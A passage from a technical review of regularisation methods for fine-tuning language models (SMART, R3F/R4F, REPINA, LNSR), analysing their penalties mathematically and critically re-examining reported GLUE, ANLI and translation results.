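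Miyato and colleagues also used a very small number, $10^{-6}$, but only to find the perturbation's direction. They then scaled the perturbation up to its full size, a length of 2.0 in their best MNIST model. SMART leaves the final perturbation at $10^{-5}$ per coordinate. How large this is relative to the embedding depends on the embedding's scale, so *SiFT for Improved Generalization* describes a variant that normalises each token's embedding before perturbing it.

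Anyone reusing the method should check the code for these details. With its default settings, Flavio Schneider's *smart pytorch* (2022), an open-source reimplementation, in effect trains against large random noise. It adds the raw gradient times 0.001 to the noise, then divides each token's noise by its largest entry instead of clipping it, so the largest entry ends up near 1, about 100,000 times the paper's radius. Because the raw gradient is very small so close to the clean embedding, the noise keeps almost the same random direction it started with.

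### The penalty shrinks with the square of the perturbation

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the divergence has no constant term, because it is zero at $\delta=0$, and no linear term, because its gradient is zero there too. The leading term is quadratic. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness*, derived it for a broad family of divergences that includes KL. For the symmetrised KL divergence, their result gives

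$$\ell_s\approx \delta^\top J^\top\,\text{diag}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{f}\right)J\,\delta=\sum_k\frac{(J\delta)_k^2}{f_k},$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the label probabilities with respect to the embeddings, and $(J\delta)_k$ is the change in the probability $f_k$ of label $k$. With two labels and a probability $p$ for one of them, this is $(\Delta p)^2/\big(p(1-p)\big)$.

Suppose the worst perturbation moves $p$ from 0.5 to 0.501. The penalty is then 0.000004. Jiang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, 3 or 5, so it adds at most 0.00002 to a task loss of 0.69. A shift to 0.51 would raise the penalty a hundredfold, but it would still add at most 0.002. A model whose prediction shifts that much is extremely sensitive to its input embeddings. If $p$ kept changing at that rate, moving each coordinate by 0.0005 would take it from 0.5 to 1.

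So at a radius of $10^{-5}$, the penalty can matter only where the model's output changes very sharply around a training example. It constrains the slope at the example but barely constrains the output as far away as a different word's embedding. The paper's illustration shows the output staying nearly constant across a visible neighbourhood of each training point, which is much more than a penalty with this radius can enforce.

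The quadratic form also makes $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ nearly interchangeable. To second order, the strength of the penalty depends on $\lambda\epsilon^2$, so raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ at $\lambda=1$ should have the same effect as raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 100 at $\epsilon=10^{-5}$. But Jiang and colleagues report different effects: they saw only slight differences in performance across that range of $\epsilon$, yet call the regularisation unreasonably strong once $\lambda$ reaches 100. Either the reported ranges are imprecise, or the runs did not behave as the algorithm on paper would.

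The choice of divergence matters little for changes this small. Jamoussi and Kountouris (2026), in *Explaining f-Divergence-Based Regularization via Local Curvature and Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, build on the classical result that all f-divergences have the same quadratic form for small changes, up to a constant factor. Using symmetrised KL instead of plain KL therefore amounts to doubling $\lambda$. Cheng and colleagues found that symmetric divergences worked better on ordinary and out-of-domain data, while asymmetric ones worked better on adversarial datasets. But their noise had a length of only 0.001 per token, so these differences are more likely due to the constant factor or chance than to the shape of the divergence.

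The formula also explains why a single gradient step is enough. Label probabilities sum to 1, so with two labels the prediction can change in only one independent way, and the matrix in the formula has only one direction in which changing the embeddings has any effect. The gradient at almost any random starting point lies along that direction. MNLI's three labels allow two such directions. Jiang and colleagues saw only minor improvements from more steps, and Miyato and colleagues found one step sufficient on images.

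This weakens one argument for worst-case perturbations over random ones. Miyato and colleagues point out that random noise penalises the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure sensitivity in different directions, whereas the worst case penalises only the largest. In a two-label task only one eigenvalue is above zero, so both methods penalise that eigenvalue. For perturbations of the same Euclidean length, random noise penalises it less by a factor equal to the number of coordinates, but a larger $\lambda$ or more noise can make up for that.

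### The Bregman proximal term

SMART's other component limits how fast the model's predictions change during training. At update $t$, the full method looks for weights that minimise

$$\mathcal{F}(\theta)+\mu\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_s\big(f(x_i;\theta),f(x_i;\tilde\theta_t)\big),\qquad \tilde\theta_t=(1-\beta)\,\theta_t+\beta\,\tilde\theta_{t-1}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the objective given earlier and $\mu=1$. The reference model, with weights $\tilde\theta_t$, is a moving average of the models from earlier updates. The current and reference models receive the same clean text, and the term grows when their predictions differ. The weights can move freely as long as the predictions stay similar. The term is meant to stop aggressive updates from erasing what the model learned in pre-training.

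The simplest version of the method uses the current model as the reference. That would not work with the paper's settings, which take only one gradient step per update. The two models are identical at the start of the step, so their divergence and its gradient are zero, and the term would have no effect apart from the randomness of dropout. The moving average lags behind the current model, so the term has a nonzero gradient.

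Jiang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.99 for the first tenth of training and to 0.999 afterwards, so the average covers roughly the last 100 updates at first and the last 1,000 later. That is a small fraction of a run on MNLI, which takes tens of thousands of updates. On the much smaller RTE, six passes through the training set in batches of 32 take only about 470 updates, and the starting weights would still make up about 41% of the average at the end. Those weights include a randomly initialised head, so the reference model is still poor at the task for much of the run, and the term probably discourages confident predictions as much as it preserves old knowledge.

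### Accuracy on GLUE

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-large. They reran the BERT baseline and took the RoBERTa baseline from its developers' published results. The scores are for the development sets.

| Task | BERT-base | with SMART | RoBERTa-large | with SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 84.5 | 85.6 | 90.2 | 91.1 |
| RTE | 63.5 | 71.2 | 86.6 | 92.0 |
| CoLA | 54.7 | 59.1 | 68.0 | 70.6 |
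| STS-B (Pearson) | 89.2 | 90.0 | 92.4 | 92.8 |

The RTE gains look the most impressive but rest on the fewest examples. The 7.7 points for BERT amount to about 21 questions, and the 5.4 points for RoBERTa to 15. The paper gives no spread over random seeds. The BERT baseline also looks low, since plain fine-tuning scored 69.3 and SMART 70.8 when Kanashiro Pereira and colleagues reran the comparison. In the original paper's ablation, removing the smoothness penalty lowered the RTE score by only 0.4 points. The MNLI gain is smaller but covers about 110 of nearly 10,000 sentence pairs, so it is less likely to be due to sampling error.

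On GLUE's private test sets, RoBERTa with SMART scored 65.1 on CoLA and 87.9 on RTE, the latter 4 points below its development score. An ensemble of ordinary RoBERTa models scored 67.8 on CoLA and 88.2 on RTE, though combining models gave it an advantage. SMART did better on some other tasks, and its overall GLUE score was 88.4, against 88.5 for the ensemble. T5, which has 11 billion parameters to SMART's 356 million, scored 89.7.

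If the method works by preventing overfitting, it should help most when training data are scarce. Jiang and colleagues tested this on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled like those in MNLI. They started from MT-DNN, a version of BERT already trained on several tasks at once.

| Share of SNLI's training data | Examples | MT-DNN | MT-DNN with SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 549 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
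| 1% | 5,493 | 85.2 | 86.0 |
| 10% | 54,936 | 88.4 | 88.7 |
| 100% | 549,367 | 91.5 | 91.6 |

The gain shrinks with more data, as the overfitting argument predicts, but it is always less than one point. With 549 examples, plain BERT scored 52.5, so nearly all of the improvement over BERT came from MT-DNN's earlier training on related tasks. On SciTail, a set of science questions, the gains were between 0.2 and 0.4 points and did not clearly depend on the amount of data.

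The penalty has not helped everywhere. The developers of *BERTer* (2024) applied it to three tasks and saw accuracy improve only on paraphrase detection.

### Adversarial NLI

Jiang and colleagues also tested SMART on Adversarial NLI (ANLI) and present the result as evidence of robustness to adversarial attack. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) built the dataset by paying people to write examples that a model would misclassify. Each writer received a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a statement that had this relation to the passage. The writer saw the model's label probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later ones. Other people then checked the statements that the model had misclassified, and only verified ones went into the development and test sets.

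In the first round, writers tried to fool BERT-large. In the second and third rounds, they tried to fool groups of RoBERTa models whose training data also included the examples from earlier rounds. The three test sets have 3,200 examples in total. The three labels are equally common, so random guessing scores 33%.

| Trained on ANLI alone | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
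| RoBERTa-large, passage hidden | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | – |
| RoBERTa-large | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 51.9 |
| RoBERTa-large with SMART | 72.4 | 50.3 | 49.5 | 56.9 |

SMART's overall gain is 5.0 points. The paper's text gives 5.2 because it compares SMART's development score with the baseline's test score. With 3,200 examples, the gain is well beyond the error from sampling questions. However, the baseline comes from Nie and colleagues, so differences in tuning between the two groups could account for part of the gain.

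Almost all of the gain comes from rounds 2 and 3, where ordinary RoBERTa did barely better than a version that never saw the passage. SMART may have helped the model use the passage, or pick up clues in the wording of the statements. A SMART model trained without the passages would have distinguished between these two explanations, but Jiang and colleagues did not report one. When they added MNLI and other datasets to the training data, the overall gain was 3.4 points, and the round 1 score fell from 73.8 to 72.4.

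None of this measures resistance to small perturbations. In one ANLI example, the passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons, and the statement claims that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. The model wrongly classified the statement as following from the passage. In another, a crowd chants the name of a goose that has run onto a rugby field, and the statement says the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This does follow from the passage, but the model classified it as not following.

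These questions are new, not altered versions of ones the model had answered correctly, so there is no perturbation to compare in size with $\epsilon$. Nie and colleagues labelled 500 development examples per round by the kind of inference they need. On average, 58% needed reasoning or outside facts, and 27% involved numbers, mostly dates and ages. Learning to ignore tiny changes to its embeddings does not teach a model those outside facts. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, later hand-coded all three development sets in finer detail.

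Some of the questions even require more sensitivity. Changing a word or two in the statement about weapons would make it true, and a good model's output has to change accordingly.

The writers also never attacked a model trained with SMART. They looked for weaknesses in BERT and ordinary RoBERTa, and a different model may avoid some of these simply because it makes different errors. For example, after training on the first two rounds, BERT scored 33.4 on round 3, while the RoBERTa models that the writers had faced scored 20.4, even though RoBERTa is generally the stronger model. SMART's gain on ANLI is good evidence of better accuracy on hard questions.

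### Training cost

Jiang and colleagues count three more forward passes and three more backward passes per SMART update than in plain fine-tuning. They report that training takes about three times as long and uses twice as much GPU memory. The trained model runs at normal speed.

Kanashiro Pereira and colleagues measured a smaller difference with BERT-base on an A100 GPU. Plain fine-tuning took an average of 69.6 minutes across eight GLUE tasks, and SMART took 110.9, or 1.6 times as long. On MNLI, they took 220 and 370 minutes. The paper's formula for SMART leaves out the proximal term, so these timings may cover only the smoothness penalty.

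## R3F: replacing the worst case with random noise

SMART uses most of its extra computation to search for the change to the embeddings that alters the prediction most. R3F replaces this search with random noise. Aghajanyan and colleagues at Facebook reported that R3F matched or beat SMART on many tasks with less computation. They attributed the gains to less representational collapse.

### R3F and R4F

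R3F stands for "Robust Representations through Regularized Finetuning". It uses the consistency penalty introduced earlier, adding noise $z$ to the embeddings and measuring the symmetrised KL divergence between the clean and noisy predictions. Each coordinate of $z$ is drawn independently from either a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ or the uniform distribution between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$. Aghajanyan and colleagues set $\sigma$ to $10^{-5}$, tried both distributions and chose $\lambda$ from 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. SMART starts its search from Gaussian noise of the same size, so R3F amounts to SMART without the gradient step and the proximal term.

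A variant called R4F also restricts the head. It divides each of the head's weight matrices by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This makes the head at most 1-Lipschitz, so the outputs for two hidden states are never further apart than the states themselves. R4F doesn't apply to text generation, where the method treats the head as having no weights of its own.

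### The trust-region argument

A trust-region method limits how far each update can move a model. Ideally, Aghajanyan and colleagues would limit the change in the distribution of the hidden states that the encoder $f$ computes with weights $\theta_f$:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta+\Delta\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{KL}\big(p(f(\cdot;\theta_f))\,\|\,p(f(\cdot;\theta_f+\Delta\theta_f))\big)=\epsilon.$$

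R3F has no direct access to that distribution, so it uses the model's predictions instead. This leads to SMART's smoothness penalty, but R3F replaces the maximum in that penalty with a random draw.

This argument has two gaps. First, a trust region compares old and new weights on the same text, while R3F compares two versions of a text under the same weights. Second, a model could be perfectly smooth around every training example and still drift far from its pre-trained state. SMART's proximal term does compare old and new weights, but R3F leaves it out.

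The step from hidden states to predictions is also doubtful. According to the paper's appendix, if the head's largest singular value is 1, the hidden states' distribution changes no more than the outputs' distribution. The derivation uses the determinant of the head's matrix, but only square matrices have determinants, and a classification head's matrix isn't square because it turns about a thousand numbers into two or three. For such a head the inequality is reversed, because passing two distributions through the same function cannot increase the KL divergence between them. The hidden states can change in any direction the head ignores without changing the predictions. The case for R3F and R4F therefore rests on their experiments.

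### What random noise can and cannot promise

For a small perturbation $\delta$ of $d$ coordinates, the output changes by $J\delta$. If the coordinates are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the products $\delta_j\delta_k$ of different coordinates average to zero and each $\delta_j^2$ averages $\sigma^2$. The squared drift therefore averages

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|^2=\sigma^2\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}^2=\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2.$$

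The squared Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F^2$ is also the sum of the squared singular values of $J$. A worst-case perturbation of length $r$ points along the direction that $J$ stretches most, so only the largest singular value $\|J\|_2$ counts:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\|J\delta\|^2=r^2\|J\|_2^2.$$

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proved a general version of this link in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019). For networks made of linear pieces, training against worst-case perturbations is equivalent to penalising a norm of this kind at the training examples. Transformers are not made of linear pieces, so for them the equivalence is only approximate and holds for small perturbations.

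To compare the two at equal length, set $r^2=d\sigma^2$, the average squared length of the random noise. The worst-case squared drift is then larger by the factor

$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2\|J\|_2^2}{\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2}=\frac{d}{\|J\|_F^2/\|J\|_2^2}.$$

The denominator is the stable rank of the Jacobian. It is 1 if the output responds to only one direction, and equals the number of outputs if the output responds equally strongly to that many directions.

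For one token's vector with $d=768$ and three outputs, the stable rank is between 1 and 3, so the factor is between 256 and 768. For example, singular values of 2, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of $6/4=1.5$ and a factor of 512. If the outputs are probabilities that sum to 1, they can change in only two independent ways, so the stable rank is at most 2 and the factor is at least 384.

Training with random noise gives some protection against the worst case. The largest singular value can't exceed the Frobenius norm, so if random noise doesn't change the model's outputs at all, no small change in any direction will. In practice the outputs always change a little, which makes the guarantee loose. If random noise typically moves the three outputs by 0.01, a worst-case change of the same length would move them by 0.16 to 0.28, which can be enough to flip a label. This reasoning applies only to small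 changes around the training examples, so it gives no guarantee for a synonym or a typo.

As in the two-label case discussed under SMART, more noise or a larger $\lambda$ could close the gap in strength. Miyato and colleagues also point out that each random draw pushes the weights in a different direction, whereas the worst-case direction is much more stable from step to step and so gives a less noisy training signal. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their test error was 6.67% with dropout alone, 6.30% with an added random-noise penalty and 5.81% with a worst-case one. With only 4,000 labelled photographs, the error was 18.56% with the random-noise penalty and 14.87% with the worst-case one.

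R3F's published settings don't narrow the gap in strength. For the text of 128 tokens considered earlier, with two labels and normally distributed gradients, R3F's penalty would be about 60,000 times smaller than SMART's already tiny penalty at the same $\lambda$.

Something other than the noise may therefore contribute to R3F's effect. Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned with dropout at a rate of 0.1, which typically changes a vector by about a third of its length. If the clean and noisy passes dropped different values, as they would by default in common software, the penalty mostly measured how much dropout changed the model's output. A run with $\sigma=0$ would show how much the noise contributes, but the paper doesn't include one.

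### GLUE scores and training cost

Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on seven GLUE tasks. They left out STS-B because its output is a score and their KL penalty needs probabilities. Their stronger baseline, Standard++, trains for longer and corrects the same optimiser detail that Mosbach and colleagues identified. The table gives median development scores, taken over ten runs according to the paper.

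| Task | Standard | Standard++ | SMART | R3F | R4F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 90.2 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| RTE | 86.6 | 87.4 | 89.5 | 88.4 | 88.3 |
| MRPC | 84.4 | 89.1 | 83.9 | 91.2 | 90.1 |
| CoLA | 66.2 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.6 | 70.1 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 96.4 | 96.9 | 96.6 | 96.2 | 96.8 |

R3F scores lowest on SST-2 and R4F scores lowest on MNLI, although the paper's text says that both methods improve on both baselines on every task. On RTE, R3F answers about three more questions correctly than Standard++, and SMART answers about three more than R3F. R3F's largest lead over SMART is 7.3 points on MRPC, largely because SMART scores below even standard fine-tuning there. The best evidence for R3F is on CoLA, where it beats the stronger baseline by 2.2 points.

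The RTE baseline is also odd. The paper gives 87.4 as both the best and the median Standard++ score, which would require at least half of the ten runs to tie for first place. In the table of best runs, R3F reaches 88.5 on RTE, while SMART's published score is 92.0.

R3F also raised summarisation scores when added to BART, a model that reads a text and writes another. ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a human summary, rose from 44.2 to 44.4 on news articles and from 24.2 to 30.3 on Reddit posts.

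Aghajanyan and colleagues count a backward pass as two forward passes, so a training step takes the compute of 3 forward passes for plain fine-tuning, 4 for R3F and at least 6 for SMART. The figure for R3F is too low, because the gradient has to flow back through the noisy pass as well as the clean one. Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, count two effective backward passes for R3F, which raises its total to 6. Counted the same way, SMART takes 9, so R3F needs about two-thirds as much compute. In their own runs with BERT-large, R3F took 2.5 times as long as plain fine-tuning on average. It also needed the most memory of the methods they compared.

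### Representational collapse

Representational collapse means a loss of general information. Aghajanyan and colleagues measured it with three probing tests rather than by distance from the pre-trained states, because adding the same constant to every state would move them all without destroying any information.

- They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it and trained a new linear layer for each of six other GLUE tasks. R3F or R4F scored best on every task, and standard fine-tuning scored worst.
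- They fine-tuned one model on SST-2, then on three more tasks in turn, and after each task tested how well a new linear layer could still do SST-2. The scores fell less with R4F than with standard fine-tuning.
- They repeated a cycle of four tasks three times, testing the next task before each round of training. R4F again kept more useful information.

The paper shows these results only in plots, without exact scores. The first test starts from a single task, so it can't show whether the ranking would hold after fine-tuning on other tasks. The released code covers every experiment except the probing.

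XNLI, which extends MNLI's task to 15 languages, is a less direct test. Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R Large, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, in one language and applied it to the others without further training. They expected collapse to be especially harmful here, because a model that adapts to one language may lose what it had learned about the others.

| Model | English | Swahili | Average of 15 languages |
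|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Large | 89.1 | 73.9 | 80.9 |
| with R3F | 89.4 | 72.6 | 81.2 |
| with R4F | 89.6 | 72.7 | 81.4 |

R4F improved 14 of the 15 languages and matched the average of InfoXLM, which needed a new kind of pre-training. But if R4F worked by protecting knowledge of languages other than English, those languages should have gained more than English did. They gained 0.5 points on average, the same as English. With R3F, English gained 0.3 points and the others 0.4. Swahili, where XLM-R was already weak, got worse. A small general improvement at the task would explain these results just as well as protected knowledge would.

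### REPINA and a second round of probing

R3F constrains predictions and hopes that the hidden states will follow. Razdaibiedina and colleagues constrain the states directly. Their method, REPINA, keeps a frozen copy of the pre-trained model and adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,\min_{\phi\in\Phi}\sum_x\big\|f_{\text{pre}}(x)-\phi\big(f_{\text{fin}}(x)\big)\big\|^2,$$

where $f_{\text{pre}}$ and $f_{\text{fin}}$ give the hidden states of the frozen copy and of the model in training. The function $\phi$ tries to reconstruct the old states from the new ones, so the penalty is low as long as the old information is recoverable. The choice of $\Phi$, the set of allowed functions, determines how freely the states can change. One version of REPINA allows only the identity, which ties the states to their old values. The other allows a two-layer network, which trains along with the model.

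This gives collapse a more exact meaning. For linear $\phi$, Razdaibiedina and colleagues consider random tasks, each of which is to predict a randomly weighted sum of the pre-trained state's coordinates. They prove that the penalty equals the expected error when the best linear layer for each task predicts that sum from the fine-tuned states. The proof uses the same Frobenius identity as the noise calculation above.

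They compared both versions with R3F and other methods on 13 tasks, using BERT-large and limiting the largest datasets to 10,000 training examples. For the probing test, they fine-tuned the model on each of eight tasks in turn, then froze it and trained a new linear layer for each of the other 12 tasks.

| Method | Average probing score | Average task score, successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
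| Standard++ | 39.4 | 81.2 | 34% |
| R3F | 38.5 | 82.6 | 11% |
| Training on noisy embeddings | 41.7 | 83.7 | 6% |
| REPINA, identity | 48.1 | 84.0 | 0% |
| REPINA, two-layer network | 47.1 | 84.4 | 4% |

R3F scored below standard fine-tuning after five of the eight starting tasks. It also showed no clear advantage over standard fine-tuning on a second measure, which needs no extra tasks. This measure is the geometric mean of the five largest eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between texts' hidden states, and it is high when the states spread out in several directions. Standard fine-tuning scored 396, R3F 398 and REPINA with the identity 584.

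R3F's higher average task score also depends heavily on SciTail, where standard fine-tuning did unusually badly. Over the other 12 tasks, R3F led by only about 0.2 points. Training the model to label noisy embeddings correctly, with noise of the same size and no consistency penalty, did better than R3F on all three measures.

Razdaibiedina and colleagues did not replicate the original R3F experiments exactly. They used BERT, a fixed learning rate and, on eight tasks, batches of a single text. These choices may explain why a third of the standard runs failed. Some of the probing scores are exactly at chance level, so failed runs may have lowered the averages. Their paper also gives R3F's noise a variance of $10^{-5}$, while the original uses a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$. If their code follows their formula, the noise was about 316 times larger. When they tuned the learning rate and training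 length on a few tasks, R3F came within a point of REPINA.

The original probing results come from one starting task, and the broader test found no such benefit, so the evidence that R3F reduces collapse is weak. The evidence that it reduces failed runs looks stronger, though plain noisy training reduced them even further.

### Cheap perturbations in translation

Takase and Kiyono (2021), in *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training*, asked whether worst-case perturbations justify their extra computation in machine translation. They trained transformers on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs. The faster methods replaced up to 10% of tokens with random tokens or ones with similar embeddings, or set 10% of the token vectors to zero (word dropout). The slower method added worst-case perturbations to the embeddings, with a consistency penalty like SMART's.

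They measured quality with BLEU, which compares a translation's word sequences with those of a human translation. They also tested the models after replacing 10% of the source words at random. The table shows averages over seven test sets for the larger of their two models.

| Perturbation in training | BLEU, clean text | BLEU, 10% of words replaced | Relative training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 17.8 | 1.00 |
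| Random tokens | 27.6 | 18.9 | 1.00 |
| Similar tokens | 27.4 | 23.1 | 0.92 |
| Word dropout | 27.5 | 18.6 | 1.00 |
| Worst-case, on embeddings | 27.3 | 18.1 | 0.33 |

On clean text, every perturbation helped, and the faster methods did at least as well as the worst-case one at about three times the speed. The differences between methods are only a few tenths of a point, and Takase and Kiyono don't report the spread over seeds for this experiment. With only 160,000 sentence pairs, the worst-case method scored higher, at 36.1 against 35.6 for word dropout. Word dropout matched it when trained for twice as many steps, which made their training times roughly equal.

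This supports R3F's premise that a model can get the benefit without a gradient search, but not its choice of noise, because a random token or a missing vector is a far larger change than 0.00001 per coordinate.

The methods differ more clearly on altered text. When Takase and Kiyono replaced words, the model trained with worst-case perturbations lost 9.3 points and the model trained without perturbations lost 9.1. The worst-case model still scored slightly higher on altered text, but only because it was better on clean text. Training with similar tokens reduced the drop to 4.2 points, even though the replacements in the test were random words.

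## LNSR: penalising drift at every layer above the noise

SMART and R3F compare predictions, so the hidden states can still change in any direction that doesn't affect the head's output. Layer-wise noise stability regularisation (LNSR), which Hua and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds noise at one layer and penalises the resulting change in the hidden states at every layer from there to the top. They based it on their measurements, which showed that noise from BERT's lower layers becomes volatile in the upper ones.

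### The penalty and the algorithm

Let $x^b$ be the input of layer $b$, and let $f^{b,r}$ be the function that layers $b$ to $r$ compute together. For a model with $L$ layers, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}=\sum_{r=b}^{L}\lambda^{b,r}\,\big\|f^{b,r}(x^b+\varepsilon)-f^{b,r}(x^b)\big\|^2,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I).$$

One training step goes as follows.

1. Run a batch of texts through the model and keep the hidden states.
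2. Draw fresh Gaussian noise for each text and add it to the input of layer $b$.
3. Run the noisy states through layers $b$ to $L$.
4. At each of these layers, take the squared distance between the clean and noisy states, multiply it by that layer's weight $\lambda^{b,r}$ and add up the results.
5. Add the sum to the task loss and update the weights once.

In the main experiments, the noise enters at the first layer and every $\lambda^{b,r}$ is 1. LNSR does no gradient search, so a step takes about as much compute as one of R3F.

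The LNSR penalty's term for layer $r$ measures the combined effect of layers $b$ to $r$, although Hua and colleagues describe the method as smoothing each layer. If layer 1 halves the noise and layer 2 doubles it, the drift after layer 2 is only as large as the original noise. Lower layers also affect more terms of the sum. With $b=1$ in BERT-large, layer 1 affects all 24 terms and layer 24 affects one.

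The 2021 paper gives no value for $\sigma$. In 2022, Hua and colleagues set the noise to 5% of the state's length. If the state's coordinates are around 1, that is about 0.05 per coordinate, thousands of times more than in SMART or R3F. At this size, it matters whether the code sums or averages the penalty over coordinates. A state with 1,024 coordinates has a length of 32, so the noise has a length of 1.6 and a squared length of 2.6. If the noise stayed at 5% through all 24 layers, summing would give a penalty of about 61 per token, compared with a task loss of 0.69 for a two-label classifier that gives both labels equal probability. Averaging would give a penalty of 0.06. The models learned their tasks, so the code probably averages somewhere or uses smaller weights than the formula suggests.

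### Noise that points towards neighbouring words

The 2022 paper adds a second version, in-manifold LNSR, which changes only the noise. For each token, the program finds the ten entries in the vocabulary with the closest embeddings and subtracts the token's own embedding from each. The Gram–Schmidt procedure then makes these ten difference vectors $d_j$ perpendicular to one another. The noise is a random mixture of the resulting vectors $\check d_j$:

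$$\varepsilon=\sum_{j=1}^{10}\varepsilon_j\,\check d_j,\qquad \varepsilon_j\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

The reason for this is the manifold assumption, which holds that real data lie on a thin, curved surface inside a much larger space. Hua and colleagues cite an earlier finding that BERT's word embeddings usually have a local dimension below ten. Gaussian noise in 1,024 dimensions almost always points away from such a surface, since on average only 10/1,024 of its squared length, or about 1%, falls within any given set of ten directions. Most of the penalty would then apply to changes that no real text produces.

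The construction only partly does what the paper claims, because Gram–Schmidt, as the algorithm uses it, makes the vectors perpendicular but does not give them equal lengths. The first difference vector keeps its full length, while each later one loses any component along the earlier ones. The noise is therefore stronger in some directions than in others, and it depends on the order of the neighbours. The paper's argument that the noise is standard Gaussian within the manifold requires equal lengths.

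Words with close embeddings can also differ in meaning. "Good" and "bad", for example, occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings can be close. The penalty then discourages the model from reacting to a small step from one towards the other.

In-manifold noise goes into the embedding layer only, because finding neighbours for a higher layer would require extra passes through the model.

### What the penalty does to first order

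For small noise, the change at layer $r$ is $J\varepsilon$, where $J$ is now the Jacobian of $f^{b,r}$. By the same calculation as for R3F, its squared length averages $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$. LNSR therefore penalises the squared Jacobian norms of all the layer stacks from $b$ upwards:

$$\mathcal{R}\approx\sigma^2\sum_{r=b}^{L}\lambda^{b,r}\,\|J^{b,r}\|_F^2.$$

This connects it to Tikhonov regularisation, a classical way to keep a fitted function smooth by penalising the squares of its derivatives. For a function $y$ of one variable, Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, gives the general form

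$$\Omega(y)=\sum_{m}\int h_m(x)\left(\frac{d^m y}{dx^m}\right)^2dx,$$

with weights $h_m$ that are never negative. LNSR's leading term is the case with first derivatives only.

A single random draw per text gives the right penalty on average, but the estimate varies from draw to draw. *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* (Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues, 2018) derives the variance for very small noise. If the Jacobian has $k$ equal nonzero singular values, the formula implies a typical error of $\sqrt{2/k}$ for one text, relative to the true value. That is 141% when $k=1$, as in R3F on a two-label task, and 14% when $k=100$. LNSR compares vectors of 1,024 coordinates per token, so its training signal may be much less noisy than R3F's, though nobody has published the relevant $k$ for BERT.

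### The second-order claim

Hua and colleagues go further and claim that LNSR also penalises second derivatives, in a form that can never be negative. To test this, take one coordinate $f$ of the output and expand it to third order:

$$f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x)=J\varepsilon+\tfrac12\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon+\tfrac16\sum_{i,j,k}T_{ijk}\,\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j\varepsilon_k+\dots$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and $T$ holds the third derivatives. Squaring this and averaging over Gaussian noise removes every product with an odd number of noise factors. What remains is

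$$\sigma^2\|J\|^2+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}\Big[(\operatorname{tr}H)^2+2\operatorname{tr}(H^2)\Big]+\sigma^4\sum_{i,j}J_i\,T_{ijj}+O(\sigma^6),$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The 2022 paper's formula has no third-derivative term, and it has the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of $H$ in place of $2\operatorname{tr}(H^2)$. The derivation uses $\sigma^4$ as the average of $\varepsilon_i^4$, but for Gaussian noise the average is $3\sigma^4$. It also counts the off-diagonal products once instead of twice. For example, if $f(x)=x^2$, noise at $x=0$ changes the output by $\varepsilon^2$, so the squared change averages $3\sigma^4$. The corrected formula gives this value, but the published one gives $\sigma^4$.

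The missing third-derivative term is a more serious problem, because it can be negative. Hua and colleagues drop everything beyond second order before they square the expansion. But the product of the first- and third-order terms has four noise factors, as does the squared second-order term, so both scale as $\sigma^4$. For $f(x)=\sin x$ at $x=0$, the curvature is zero and the published formula gives $\sigma^2$, but the true average is about $\sigma^2-\sigma^4$. The $-\sigma^4$ comes from multiplying the slope, 1, by the third derivative, −1.

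So LNSR equals a Tikhonov penalty only to leading order. The full penalty is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, but its second-order part can be. LNSR builds on *Adding noise to the input of a model* (Rifai, Glorot and colleagues, 2011), which already includes a similar product of Jacobian and third derivative among the fourth-order terms of its expansion.

The leading term may still account for most of the effect. In *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) compared it with the rest of the effect in small six-layer networks, adding noise to every layer except the output. The leading term was larger for noise variances from 0.1 to 4, both before training and during the first 100 steps. Those networks had 256 units per layer and no attention, so the result may not hold for 5% noise in BERT.

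### Training on noisy inputs instead

The older alternative is to add noise to the input and train the model to give the right answer anyway, with no penalty. Bishop worked out what this does. With squared error and one output, the average loss is approximately

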